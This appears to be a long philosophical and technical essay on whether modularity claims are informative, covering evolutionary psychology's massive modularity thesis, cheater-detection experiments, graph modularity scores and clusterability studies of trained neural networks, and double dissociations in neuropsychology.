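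On this view, domain specificity follows from specialisation, because a mechanism that handles information in a special way can work only on information in the right form. A system for estimating how many things are in view needs a scene that other systems have already divided into objects, and a system for understanding speech needs a representation of sound waves. Barrett and Kurzban distinguish the inputs a module evolved to process from the inputs that actually trigger it. Similarly, a vending machine is designed to accept certain coins but accepts anything with the right size and weight, including some foreign coins and metal washers.

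This definition excludes atoms. A carbon atom has the same structure in a brain as in a lump of coal, so natural selection did not shape it for a job in the brain. A neuron doesn't qualify just because the brain's activity depends on it, and Barrett and Kurzban say that functional systems require whole strings of neurons. The line is a little less clear for single cells, because they count each of the body's millions of hair follicles as a separate module, and someone could argue similarly for a single cell that detects edges. But that cell would qualify because of its evolved job, which is a stricter condition than the one in the triviality argument.

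### Qualifying is still easy

The condition about inputs excludes almost nothing. Modus ponens is the rule of logic that takes us from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off". Barrett and Kurzban count it as domain specific because it operates only on if-then statements, even though people can use it on any subject. They also say that no computational mechanism can process every kind of information in every way. If so, every computation is domain specific in their sense, which is close to what Miłkowski found with physical computers. We then learn nothing about the mind from being told that its mechanisms are domain specific.

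The condition about natural selection looks more demanding, because it seems to rule out Miłkowski's modules for black and white ballpoint pens, since none of our distant ancestors had a pen. But Barrett and Kurzban want to leave room for reading modules, even though people have been reading for too short a time for natural selection to have built a mechanism for it. They suggest that a reader might use the evolved system for recognising objects as it is, that practice might modify that system, or that the developing brain might split off a new module that handles only text. They think the last of these is highly plausible. The new module would be a new instance of an evolved type, much as the immune system produces new responses to germs that no ancestor ever met.

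If people read with the object-recognition system, whether modified or not, an injury that destroys either reading or object recognition should damage the other. If they read with a separate text module, the other ability could survive. So a claim about how people read can be tested. But the definition of a module fits all of these possibilities, and it is hard to think of a skill it could not fit. Someone could even defend the ballpoint pen module as a new instance of an evolved system for handling tools.

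### Barrett and Kurzban on the charge of triviality

Barrett and Kurzban drop many of Fodor's features from the concept of a module, but they argue that what remains "is not vacuous", because researchers who use it have to look for specialisation and say in advance which inputs should affect a mechanism. One of their examples is a 1995 experiment in which Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave some people probability problems with the numbers written as frequencies, such as "8 out of 10", and gave others the same problems with probabilities, such as 0.8. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, but people solved the problems more accurately with frequencies, which suggests that the mechanism involved accepts frequencies more readily than probabilities.

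This result could have come out differently, but it concerns only one mechanism. On the general thesis, Barrett and Kurzban concede that asking whether a system "is or is not" modular "is not useful", because all the brain's systems carry out specific tasks and can therefore be seen as modular. They would rather ask what computational properties each system has. They also say that their view is "essentially logically entailed" by the computational theory of mind, on which thinking consists of operations on representations. Anyone who accepts that theory is therefore already committed to the mind being modular in their sense. The thesis could still be false if the mind does not compute, but most critics of massive modularity do not dispute that it does.

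They do say that evolutionary psychologists could be wrong, because the mind's mechanisms might turn out to be more general-purpose than proposed. But they describe this as finding "modules with very general functions". Such a finding would refute a claim about how specialised the mechanisms are without refuting the claim that they are modules. So if anything can be tested here, it is the degree of specialisation.

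### Is the dispute only about a word?

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, agree that the general thesis is nearly empty, and think this shows that the long debate about it was a misunderstanding. They start from the fact that we can describe one thing at several levels. We can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by the molecule responsible for the taste, and it would be a mistake to complain that a drawing of the molecule leaves out the taste. They distinguish three levels for the mind:

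- Intentional: a person sees, believes, pays attention and decides.
- Functional: there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the person's seeing and deciding is the result of many of them working together.
- Implementational: there are cells, chemicals and electrical signals.

Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor's modules at the intentional level. In their view, encapsulation means being cut off from a central place where everything the person knows comes together, and the functional level has no such place. Each functional mechanism takes only its own inputs, so all are equally encapsulated. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level and use "module" to mean a mechanism with an evolved function. In that sense, massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic", because natural selection is the only known source of complex design in living things. Pietraszewski and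 Wertz advise evolutionary psychologists to stop using the word "module" and speak of functional mechanisms instead.

They also see little point in counting mechanisms, since the number depends on how finely we divide their functions, as Woodward and Cowie found. Villena raises the same difficulty about the problems that mechanisms evolved to solve. Choosing a mate might be one problem or dozens, and we have no rule for where to stop dividing.

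Fodor would have agreed with part of this. Pietraszewski and Wertz quote his remark that some people use "module" for anything that has its own box in a psychologist's flow diagram. He took it for granted that the mind has such parts, and kept "modularity" for a more contentious claim. But Pietraszewski and Wertz's account of that claim is doubtful. We don't need to imagine a central self who knows the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines to ask whether the mechanism that estimates those lengths uses the stored result of measuring them. Pietraszewski and Wertz accept that one can describe visual illusions in this way, but they object to treating encapsulation as a property that a mechanism has apart from any particular information. That objection is fair, but an experiment can still refute the claim that this mechanism does not use that information.

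Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that the two sides do disagree about something, because most people on both sides think of modules as domain specific. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in 1992 about modules for recognising faces, using tools and caring for children. Some of their critics argue that primate intelligence is not divided this way. This disagreement does not depend on Fodor's encapsulation, and experiments and observations can help settle it.

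Egeland adds that domain specificity does not follow from the theory of natural selection. A simplified version of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population, is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its fitness, treated here as its number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. Suppose one mouse has 1 cm whiskers and leaves one offspring, another has 3 cm whiskers and leaves three, and the offspring have the same whisker length as their parents. The covariance is 1 and the average fitness is 2, so the average length rises from 2 to 2.5 cm. The equation works the same way whether the trait is the accuracy of a mechanism for detecting cheats or the speed of a general-purpose reasoner, so we cannot derive from it that minds consist of specialised mechanisms.

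This reply works well for Tooby and Cosmides, whose modules each have a narrow subject matter. It works less well for Barrett and Kurzban, whom Egeland also counts as defenders of domain specificity. Their domains can be as broad as all if-then statements, and almost any mechanism would count as domain specific in that sense. To disagree about domain specificity, people must first say how narrow a domain has to be. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, treat domain specificity as a matter of degree. A desktop computer is more domain general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus. They suspect that in many evolutionary scenarios we will have no robust way to separate specific mechanisms from general ones.

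### Massive modularity as a source of hypotheses

Villena proposes valuing massive modularity as a guide to discovery, so that researchers don't have to defend the general thesis. A researcher begins with a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors probably faced, guesses what mechanism could have evolved to solve it, and derives a prediction that would be surprising if the guess were wrong. For example, someone who thinks anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment might predict that people will be less angry with someone who harmed them if that person gained a lot by it. Villena reports that this prediction succeeded.

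This success supports the hypothesis about anger. As Villena says, it does not support the thesis that the whole mind is modular, and a failure would not have counted against that thesis either. The method can also produce incompatible guesses. Some evolutionary psychologists have proposed that people have an evolved mechanism for homicide, while others have proposed that homicide is a by-product of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

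Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, describe the starting point of the method as a gambit. Biologists have separate theories about topics such as parental care and the exchange of favours, and evolutionary psychologists assume that the mind has separate mechanisms to match. Natural selection might not have divided the mind the way biologists divided their subject. The assumption is reasonable if it keeps leading to good predictions, but to know whether it helps, we would have to compare its record with that of other assumptions.

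### The cheater-detection module

The best-known hypothesis from this approach appears in *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989). Cooperation for mutual benefit could not have evolved if cheats had regularly taken the benefits and given nothing back. Cosmides therefore proposed that people have a mechanism specialised for reasoning about social exchange, which looks for people who take a benefit without giving what they owe or meeting the requirement.

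Cosmides tested this with the Wason selection task. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, that show A, T, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 would break the rule. Typically only about 10% of people get this right.

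Now suppose the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18, and the cards describe four people: one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 25 and one aged 16. The puzzle has the same logical form, but it is much easier to see that we should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. According to *Reason and less*, correct answers rise from around 6% to around 80% when the rule is a social contract of this kind.

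To rule out the possibility that a familiar story simply helps people reason logically, Cosmides reversed some of the contracts, so that the rule became "If you pay the cost, then you take the benefit." Someone following logic should then check those who paid and those who did not take the benefit, while someone looking for cheats should check those who took the benefit and those who did not pay. People tended to choose the cards that would expose a cheat, as Cosmides's hypothesis predicts, even though this choice is a logical mistake.

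Barrett and Kurzban describe a similar result from 1992. The rule was that people who have worked for 15 years receive a pension. When participants took the worker's point of view, they looked for employers who had withheld an earned pension. When they took the employer's point of view, they looked for workers who had received a pension without earning it. The rule was the same both times, so its logical form cannot explain the difference.

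These results count against a general skill at logic, but a mechanism somewhat broader than a cheater detector might explain them. *A cheater-detection module?* objects that people do well with "must" rules in general, and that cheating is only one way to break such a rule. Villena points out that the two hypotheses are hard to separate, because anyone who cheats on a contract also breaks a rule. Accidental violations offer one way to separate them, because someone who breaks a rule by accident isn't cheating. If the mechanism responds only to intentional cheating, as Pietraszewski and Wertz describe it, people should be worse at spotting accidental violations. A mechanism for "must" rules in general gives no reason to expect this difference.

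Another way is to compare social contracts with precautions, such as "If you do this dangerous job, you must wear a mask." *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) reports this comparison for R.M., a man with damage on both sides of the brain to the limbic system, which is important for emotion and social behaviour. R.M. did much worse with social contracts than with precautions, although other people found the two about equally hard. Both kinds of rule say what someone must do, so damage to a single mechanism for all such rules would not easily explain the difference.

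*Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* argues that researchers relied so heavily on the four-card puzzle that they had not yet tested the hypothesis. R.M.'s case does not answer this objection, because Stone and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle. The objection to the evidence is serious, but it does not suggest that the hypothesis is empty, since it assumes that a better experiment could test it.

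Cosmides's hypothesis could be refuted because it specified which inputs the mechanism responds to, and because its rivals predicted different answers to the same puzzles. If people had chosen the logically correct cards for the reversed contracts, that would have been evidence against the hypothesis. These experiments could not have refuted the general thesis of massive modularity. Even if the mechanism handles all "must" rules, it is still an evolved mechanism with a restricted range of inputs, and so a module by Barrett and Kurzban's definition. Nettle and Scott-Phillips note that the main rivals in this debate all accept the assumptions of evolutionary psychology.

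### Modules that share parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Prinz's objection that people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social impairments. If the deficit never occurs alone, perhaps the patients have lost something more general than a cheater detector. *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, a brain-imaging study by Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, suggests that this might be the ability to work out what others are thinking. Reasoning about social exchange engaged brain areas that people use for this, and reasoning about precautions did not.

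A defender can reply that modules may share parts. Pietraszewski and Wertz compare making a chair with making a canoe. The two processes differ, or they would produce the same thing, but both may use a hammer and a saw. Similarly, a cheater-detection mechanism and other social mechanisms could share the parts that represent other people's intentions, so damage to those parts would impair several social abilities together.

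This may well be right, but it makes R.M.'s case weaker evidence for a cheater detector. He may have lost some of his ability to understand intentions, which matters for detecting cheats but hardly matters for deciding who needs a mask. If so, he would have shown the same pattern even if he had never had a mechanism specifically for social exchange.

The same reply comes up in a debate about intelligence. People who do well on one kind of demanding mental task tend to do well on others, even when the tasks seem to have little in common, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Many intelligence researchers explain it by a general ability that contributes to all the tasks. Egeland contrasts this with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that people have several independent intelligences, and notes that such positions can lead to different predictions. If the abilities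 were independent, we would not expect scores on different tasks to rise and fall together.

Carruthers allows modules to share parts, and this gives the defender another explanation. Suppose a person's score on each of two tests is the sum of a contribution from a shared part and a contribution from a part that serves only that test. If all the contributions vary independently, and the two separate parts vary equally, the correlation between the scores is

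variance of shared part / (variance of shared part + variance of separate part)

The correlation is 0.5 if the shared part has the same variance as each separate part, and 0.75 if it has three times the variance. A strong correlation is therefore compatible with specialised mechanisms, although it counts against wholly independent ones.

A defender who can choose the amount of sharing after seeing the correlations can explain almost any positive correlation. The reply would be more informative if the defender said beforehand which abilities share which parts. In this simple model, abilities that share more should correlate more strongly, all else equal, and researchers could check whether they do.

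## Is the wiring of a trained network more modular than chance?

If we define modules by their functions, we have to decide how many functions a system has, and nobody has a rule for that. Herbert Simon's near decomposability, which Miłkowski wanted to build into the definition of a module, avoids this problem. It requires only that we can divide a system into parts whose components interact much more with one another than with the components of other parts.

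In a 1962 essay, Simon gives the example of a building whose rooms are separated by thick walls and divided into cubicles by thin ones. If the building starts with warm and cold spots, the cubicles in a room soon reach nearly the same temperature, but temperature differences between rooms last much longer. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, we can ignore the other rooms. Over a day, the other rooms matter, but we need only their average temperatures.

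A large open hall fails this definition. We could paint lines on the floor and call the areas between them rooms, but heat would cross the lines as easily as it moved anywhere else. The calculator whose keyboard and display share their wiring would probably fail too.

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, and even a rock is if we count its atoms as the parts. So the definition is not very informative until we specify the parts. In a neural network, the natural candidates are groups of neurons. To find out whether a network divides into such groups, we need a way to score divisions and a comparison score from a network without modules.

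### Two scores for a division

Both of the usual scores treat a network as a set of nodes joined by links. In a neural network, the nodes are neurons, and the strength of a link is usually the absolute value of the weight between two neurons.

The physicist Mark Newman's modularity score, Q, compares the links inside each group with the number we would expect by chance:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the network, l is the number of links inside a group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if we joined all the link ends at random. A network's Q is the highest score of any division of it into groups.

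The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much connection leaves each group:

n-cut = Σ W/V

W is the total strength of the links that leave a group, and V is the total strength of all the link ends attached to its nodes. A low n-cut means the network is modular. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connections that lead outside it.

Two triangles joined by a single link form a network with seven links and so fourteen link ends. Each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, so Q is 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. One of each triangle's seven link ends, about 14%, belongs to the link between the triangles, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

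Another network has six nodes in a ring, numbered 1 to 6, with an extra link between nodes 1 and 4. Like the previous network, it has seven links, and two of its nodes have three links while the other four have two. But it has no obvious parts. Its best division puts nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one group and 5 and 6 in the other, which gives a Q of about 0.12 and an n-cut of 0.70. By symmetry, grouping 1, 4, 5 and 6 together and 2 and 3 together gives the same scores. Q is therefore positive even though nothing about the network determines which group nodes 1 and 4 belong to.

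### Random networks also score well

The problem is much worse in networks with more than six nodes, because they can be divided in many more ways. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed this using networks in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so there is no modular structure to find.

Suppose such a network has 200 nodes and each pair has a 2% chance of a link. It will have about 400 links, and each node will have about four on average. If we split the nodes at random into seven equal groups, we expect about 8 links inside each group. Together, the groups then contain 14% of all the links, as chance predicts, so Q is about zero. But there are so many ways to split 200 nodes into seven groups that some put far more links inside the groups. Guimerà and colleagues calculate that one can typically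 find a split with about 36 links inside each group. Those groups contain 63% of the links, so Q is about 0.49.

They also give an approximate formula for the Q of a random network with S nodes and an average of k links per node:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/k)^(2/3)

The score falls as the number of links per node rises, because fewer divisions of a densely linked network score high by chance. By this formula, a very large random network scores above 0.3 whenever its nodes have fewer than about 12 links on average. Researchers have nevertheless used 0.3 as a threshold. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) applies Q to image classifiers' mistakes and interprets a value above 0.3 as evidence of meaningful communities.

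A non-random network can also score well without having modules. If we cut a plain ring of 100 nodes into ten arcs of ten nodes each, 10 of the 100 links run between arcs, and Q is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Moving every cut one place along gives the same score, so the choice of arcs is arbitrary. *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs* (2023) extends this kind of result to sparse networks in general by giving a minimum score for them.

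So the claim that a network has a positive Q is nearly empty, and even the claim that it has a high Q may be. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers must always compare a network's score with that of a random network. The chance term in the formula for Q can't replace this comparison, because it gives the expected score of one division chosen in advance, whereas researchers report the best division they could find.

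### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Daniel Filan and colleagues made the comparison for neural networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which they later replaced with two longer papers. They trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. After the usual training, they pruned the networks by gradually deleting 90% of the weights while training continued. They pruned because pressure to keep connections few may have helped make living things modular.

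They then ran a program that searches for a way to divide the neurons into four clusters with a low n-cut. They did the same with 200 untrained networks and with 320 shuffled copies of each trained network. If training had left the weights in no special arrangement, a trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies only about once in 321 times. Because the program also searched the shuffled copies for their best divisions, the comparison accounts for the good divisions that can arise by chance, which Guimerà and colleagues described.

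They trained ten networks on each of three sets of pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, which they shrank and converted to greyscale). They also tried dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, and trained some networks on pictures of noise with random labels.

| Training data | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
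|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| MNIST, with dropout | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with dropout | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, with dropout | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |
| 60,000 noise pictures, not learned | 2.09 | 2.08 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 noise pictures, memorised | 1.88 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |

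The test can give a negative result, since five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Poor learning probably doesn't fully explain this, because accuracy on new pictures was also about 42% with dropout, yet nine out of ten of those networks were more clusterable than their shuffles.

Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a low n-cut. An untrained network has the same layers as a trained one, so if the trained network scores better, the layout alone cannot be the reason. The untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45, and every row of the table is below that, including the rows for networks that had learned nothing from the noise. Those networks scored better than untrained ones only because pruning had deleted most of their weights, and a network with few links is easier to divide. If the researchers had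 compared trained networks only with untrained ones, they would have had to call these networks modular too.

Shuffling only moves the weights around, so a shuffled network has as many deleted weights as the trained one. If the trained network is easier to divide than its shuffled versions, the difference must come from where its weights are. The researchers also tried a gentler shuffle that rearranged only the surviving weights and left the deleted connections alone. In all the cases they examined, the trained networks were easier to divide than these shuffled versions too, so both the choice of surviving connections and the strengths of those connections contribute to the difference.

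The noise experiments show that training does not automatically produce clusters. Networks that couldn't learn the 60,000 noise pictures were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, and training them fifty times as long made little difference. Networks that memorised a smaller set were all more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusters are a by-product of learning or memorising.

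This conclusion seems right, but this degree of clustering doesn't show that a network has broken its task into meaningful pieces. The networks that memorised pure noise with random labels had the same average n-cut, 1.88, as those that learned to recognise clothing. Noise has no natural sub-tasks, such as detecting sleeves or wheels, that a network could assign to separate parts.

### How modular is more modular than chance?

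If a trained network is more clusterable than every shuffled version of it, the difference is unlikely to be luck, but it can still be small. With four clusters, an n-cut of 1.88 means about 47% of a cluster's connections, weighted by strength, lead outside it. The figure is 50% for the shuffled networks and about 58% to 61% for the untrained ones. Even the Fashion-MNIST networks with dropout, the most clusterable in the table, had 43%. These networks hardly meet Simon's definition, and the researchers called them "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

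Filan, Casper and colleagues (*Clusterability in Neural Networks*, 2021) repeated the tests with twelve clusters, 50 shuffles and more kinds of network. The simple networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were again more modular than all their shuffled versions, with or without pruning, unless the researchers had trained them with certain methods that penalise large weights. Without pruning, the difference was tiny. On MNIST, about 84% of a cluster's connections led outside it, compared with 85% in the shuffled versions.

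The evidence was weaker for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image and are much better suited to images. Most small ones did not test as more modular than their shuffled copies, and none did after pruning. A larger design trained on CIFAR-10 usually passed the test when the researchers used both dropout and pruning, but almost never otherwise. Six well-known classifiers that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

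The ImageNet classifiers also show that a score can be misleading by itself. Only about 24% of a cluster's connections lead outside it in Inception-V3, compared with about 65% in VGG-16, so Inception-V3 looks far more modular. But shuffled copies of Inception-V3 also score 24%, to the nearest whole number, while those of VGG-16 score 68%. Nearly all of Inception-V3's advantage comes from its layout, which its designers built out of separate blocks. Training had a larger effect on VGG-16's score.

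The result also depends on the number of clusters. When Filan and colleagues divided networks into two clusters, none of the 40 networks they tested scored better than all its shuffles, and on average the shuffles scored as well or slightly better. This was true even though only about 16% of each cluster's connections led outside it, which would suggest modularity if considered alone. One likely reason is that a layered network can be cut between two adjacent layers, and such a cut depends little on how the weights are arranged. The results for four, seven and ten clusters mostly agreed.

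The researchers also had to discard and retrain some networks. Training with one of the penalties on large weights occasionally produced an n-cut close to zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. In those cases the n-cut did not reflect how most of the neurons were connected. Retraining was sensible, but it means that someone had to look at the clusters before trusting the n-cut.

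Later work has found even less clustering in ordinary networks. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use a simpler score, the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. An arbitrary division into two equal clusters should score about 0.5. The best division they found in a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6, and they report similar results for Pythia, a small language model. Even this gap may overstate the clustering, because a search would probably find a division that scores slightly above 0.5 in a shuffled network too.

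### Do the clusters have separate jobs?

Near decomposability concerns how parts interact, but most people who call something a module also mean that it is specialised, and they often expect the two properties to occur together. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), which measures Q in networks modelled partly on the brain's cortex, notes that high modularity in neural systems is often associated with specialised subnetworks. Even if this is true of brains, it might not be true of artificial networks, where researchers can test it.

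Filan and colleagues tried to do so by choosing the task. In one experiment, each picture contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Such a network could sensibly use separate neurons for each digit and combine the results at the end. In the control task, the two digits were always the same, and the network only had to name the digit. The adding networks were more modular than their shuffled versions by a wider margin than the control networks were. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing, the adding networks had slightly worse n-cuts than the controls. Together, these results are weak evidence of separate processing.

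In another experiment, the researchers mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If networks used separate regions for separate kinds of picture, a network trained on the mixture should be more clusterable than one trained on either kind alone. That prediction failed, since the mixture's n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. This is evidence against separate regions, but it is far from decisive because the lines are very artificial.

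Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the clusters themselves. They call a network locally specialised if its parts perform sub-tasks that a person could understand. Checking this by hand would take too long, so they measured two properties that a specialised cluster should have: importance, meaning that the network gets worse without it, and coherence, meaning that its neurons respond to related features of a picture. They compared each cluster's neurons in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This is a good control because removing any fifty neurons will usually do some harm.

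An unusually large number of clusters were more important than their random counterparts, but the typical cluster often was not. With all four of the methods the researchers used to find clusters, the average cluster mattered less than a random group in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and more in VGG-16. A network can have unusually many important clusters even if its average cluster is unimportant. Suppose that three clusters out of ten do more damage when removed than all 19 of their random groups, while the other seven do less damage than most of theirs. Three is far more than chance would give, even though most of the clusters are unimportant. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a way to find groups of neurons worth a closer look.

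The clusters were not specialised by class. If one cluster handled ships and another handled trucks, removing a cluster should damage some classes much more than others, but it usually damaged classes more evenly than removing random neurons did.

To test coherence, Hod and colleagues had a program generate a picture that excited all of a cluster's neurons as strongly as possible. In most of their tests, such pictures excited the clusters more than similar pictures excited random groups. They take this as evidence that clusters perform coherent sub-tasks, but some of the test is circular. They found half of their sets of clusters by grouping neurons whose activity rises and falls together, so one picture would be expected to excite those neurons at the same time. In the CIFAR-10 network, these clusters scored about 1.35, where 1 means no better than random, while the clusters found from weights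 alone scored 0.87 and 1.01. In the ImageNet classifiers, the clusters found from weights scored only 4% to 10% above 1.

Another approach is to build modular wiring into a network and see whether specialisation follows. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that specialisation follows only when the separation in the wiring is extreme. Golechha and colleagues rewarded networks during training for keeping their weights inside fixed clusters. A small network that learned a kind of arithmetic became completely clustered and still solved its task. In a clustered network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But arbitrary groups of neurons in the ordinary networks also specialised in particular classes, so this result does not show that the cluster is a truck module. In a language model trained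 on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialisation, with or without clustering.

The circuits that produced particular answers were smaller in their clustered CIFAR-10 network, so an interpretability researcher would have less to search through. Modular wiring may therefore make a network easier to study even if the modules have no separate functions.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, also found that forcing weights into clusters did not produce specialised modules and made their image classifier less accurate. They then stopped constraining the weights and divided a layer into blocks of neurons that competed, so that only the most active block responded to each picture. They also rewarded the network for using all the blocks about equally. This reward did not depend on what the pictures showed, but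 pictures from related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same block about three times as often as chance would predict. The network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

When Rossigneux and Haroun left all the blocks switched on during training, the blocks still specialised, but they came to depend on one another and did not work well alone. So a network can have clustered wiring without specialised parts, or specialised parts that are not independent. A report of "modules" based on only one of these properties does not establish the others.

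A network's wiring can match the structure of its task under the right conditions. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), the researchers trained networks on a task with separate parts, using a penalty modelled on the noise in real neurons. The networks learned separate pathways for the separate inputs when the noise exponent was above zero. Otherwise, their wiring was dense and had no modules. Calling a network modular is informative here because the researchers knew what the modules should be and some of the networks did not have them.

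For large language models, the recent results are mostly negative. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked components of several Llama models according to the skills they shared, and found that they fell into communities. If a community's skills were located in it, training only that community further should improve them efficiently. But doing so gave no clear advantage over training a random set of components of the same size, and training all the components worked best. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) compared neurons that specialise in rare words with 100 random groups of the same size, and found that the specialists do not form a cluster. Neurons can also serve several tasks at once, and separate clusters cannot represent this overlap.

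### What else a score might measure

A modularity score can depend on something other than modularity, such as how hard the task is. *The Confusion is Real*, for example, treats the classes that a network has to recognise as nodes, and links two classes when the network mistakes one for the other. A community might then be a set of similar-looking animals. As the network improves, it makes fewer mistakes and the modularity score, Q, rises. When accuracy is very high, Q mainly reflects how easy the task was for the network. The paper notes that almost no confusions are left at that point, so the groupings no longer mean much even though their modularity is high.

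The n-cut of a network's weights does not seem to have this problem in such a simple form. The networks in the first three rows of the table recognised about 98% of new digits, 89% of clothes and 42% of photographs, yet the clothing networks were the most clusterable. Among networks trained in the same way on the same pictures, n-cut and accuracy appeared roughly unrelated. The noise experiments showed that n-cut does depend on whether a network learns anything at all, so a low n-cut might still reflect how much a network has had to learn.

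Another weakness of the n-cut is that it ignores the signs of the weights, so it treats two neurons as closely connected whether one strongly excites or strongly suppresses the other. That is reasonable if we care only about how much they interact, but neurons that suppress each other may be competing rather than working together. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a revised Q that rewards positive weights inside a cluster, penalises negative ones, and takes the direction of each connection into account. The researchers try every number of clusters from two to ten and keep the division with the highest score, so even a shuffled network would probably score above zero. Their scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether any one of them has modules.

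Even good measures may pick out different modules. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange and colleagues (2022) grouped neurons in some cases by the information they receive from the input and in others by their effects on the output. Methods of the same type usually produced similar clusters, but the clusters from the two types had little in common. Both sets of clusters may still be real, just as a company's staff can be grouped by who supplies their information or by who uses their work. But two researchers who both report that a network is modular may be describing different groups of neurons, and evidence for one set of modules is not evidence for the other.

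## Does selective damage show that a system has modules?

Wiring can show that a group of neurons is partly cut off from the rest, but not what the group does. To learn that, researchers damage part of a system and see which abilities suffer, or they study people with brain injuries. Some of these people can no longer recognise faces (prosopagnosia), though the rest of their thinking seems normal. Others can no longer handle complex grammar (agrammatism). These cases suggest, but do not prove, that the brain has one module for faces and another for grammar.

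### Why one patient is not enough

A person with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, because running puts more strain on the same joint. The body doesn't need separate parts for walking and running for this to happen. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses this example to explain why a single dissociation, the loss of one ability while another survives, is weak evidence for modules. Prosopagnosia, an impairment in recognising faces, might have a similar explanation. Two faces look much more alike than a chair and a kettle do, so moderate damage to a single system for recognising everything could affect faces first.

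Karl Lashley described something similar in rats in 1930. Rats that had lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any part, had serious trouble with a complex maze. Rats that had lost as much as half could still manage a simpler maze. Nobody would infer from this that rats have a module for complex mazes.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber recommended looking for a second patient with the opposite problem. If faces are simply harder to recognise than objects, no patient should be able to recognise faces but not objects. Some patients can, and together with prosopagnosic patients they form a double dissociation.

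Even opposite problems are not always enough, as the philosopher Martin Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Suppose one system performs two tasks. Performance on task 1 holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 falls steadily. Two patients might then score as follows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
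| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 5% | 20% |

Patient A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, even if both tasks depend on a single system. This can happen when B has more damage to that system and does worse than A on both tasks. Shallice therefore asks for a cross-over, in which A does better than B on task 1 and B does better than A on task 2. Different amounts of damage to a single system can't produce a cross-over if more damage never improves performance.

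The inference from a cross-over to separate mechanisms still depends on several assumptions, which Davies sets out:

- The mind consists of somewhat independent components.
- Damage removes or weakens components but does not create new ones or reorganise the rest. A patient may still find a new way of using the components that are left.
- All healthy people have the same components. Otherwise two patients might tell us about two different kinds of mind.

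The first of these is already a weak modularity thesis. Neuropsychologists who rely on it can find out which components the mind has, but they are not testing whether it has any.

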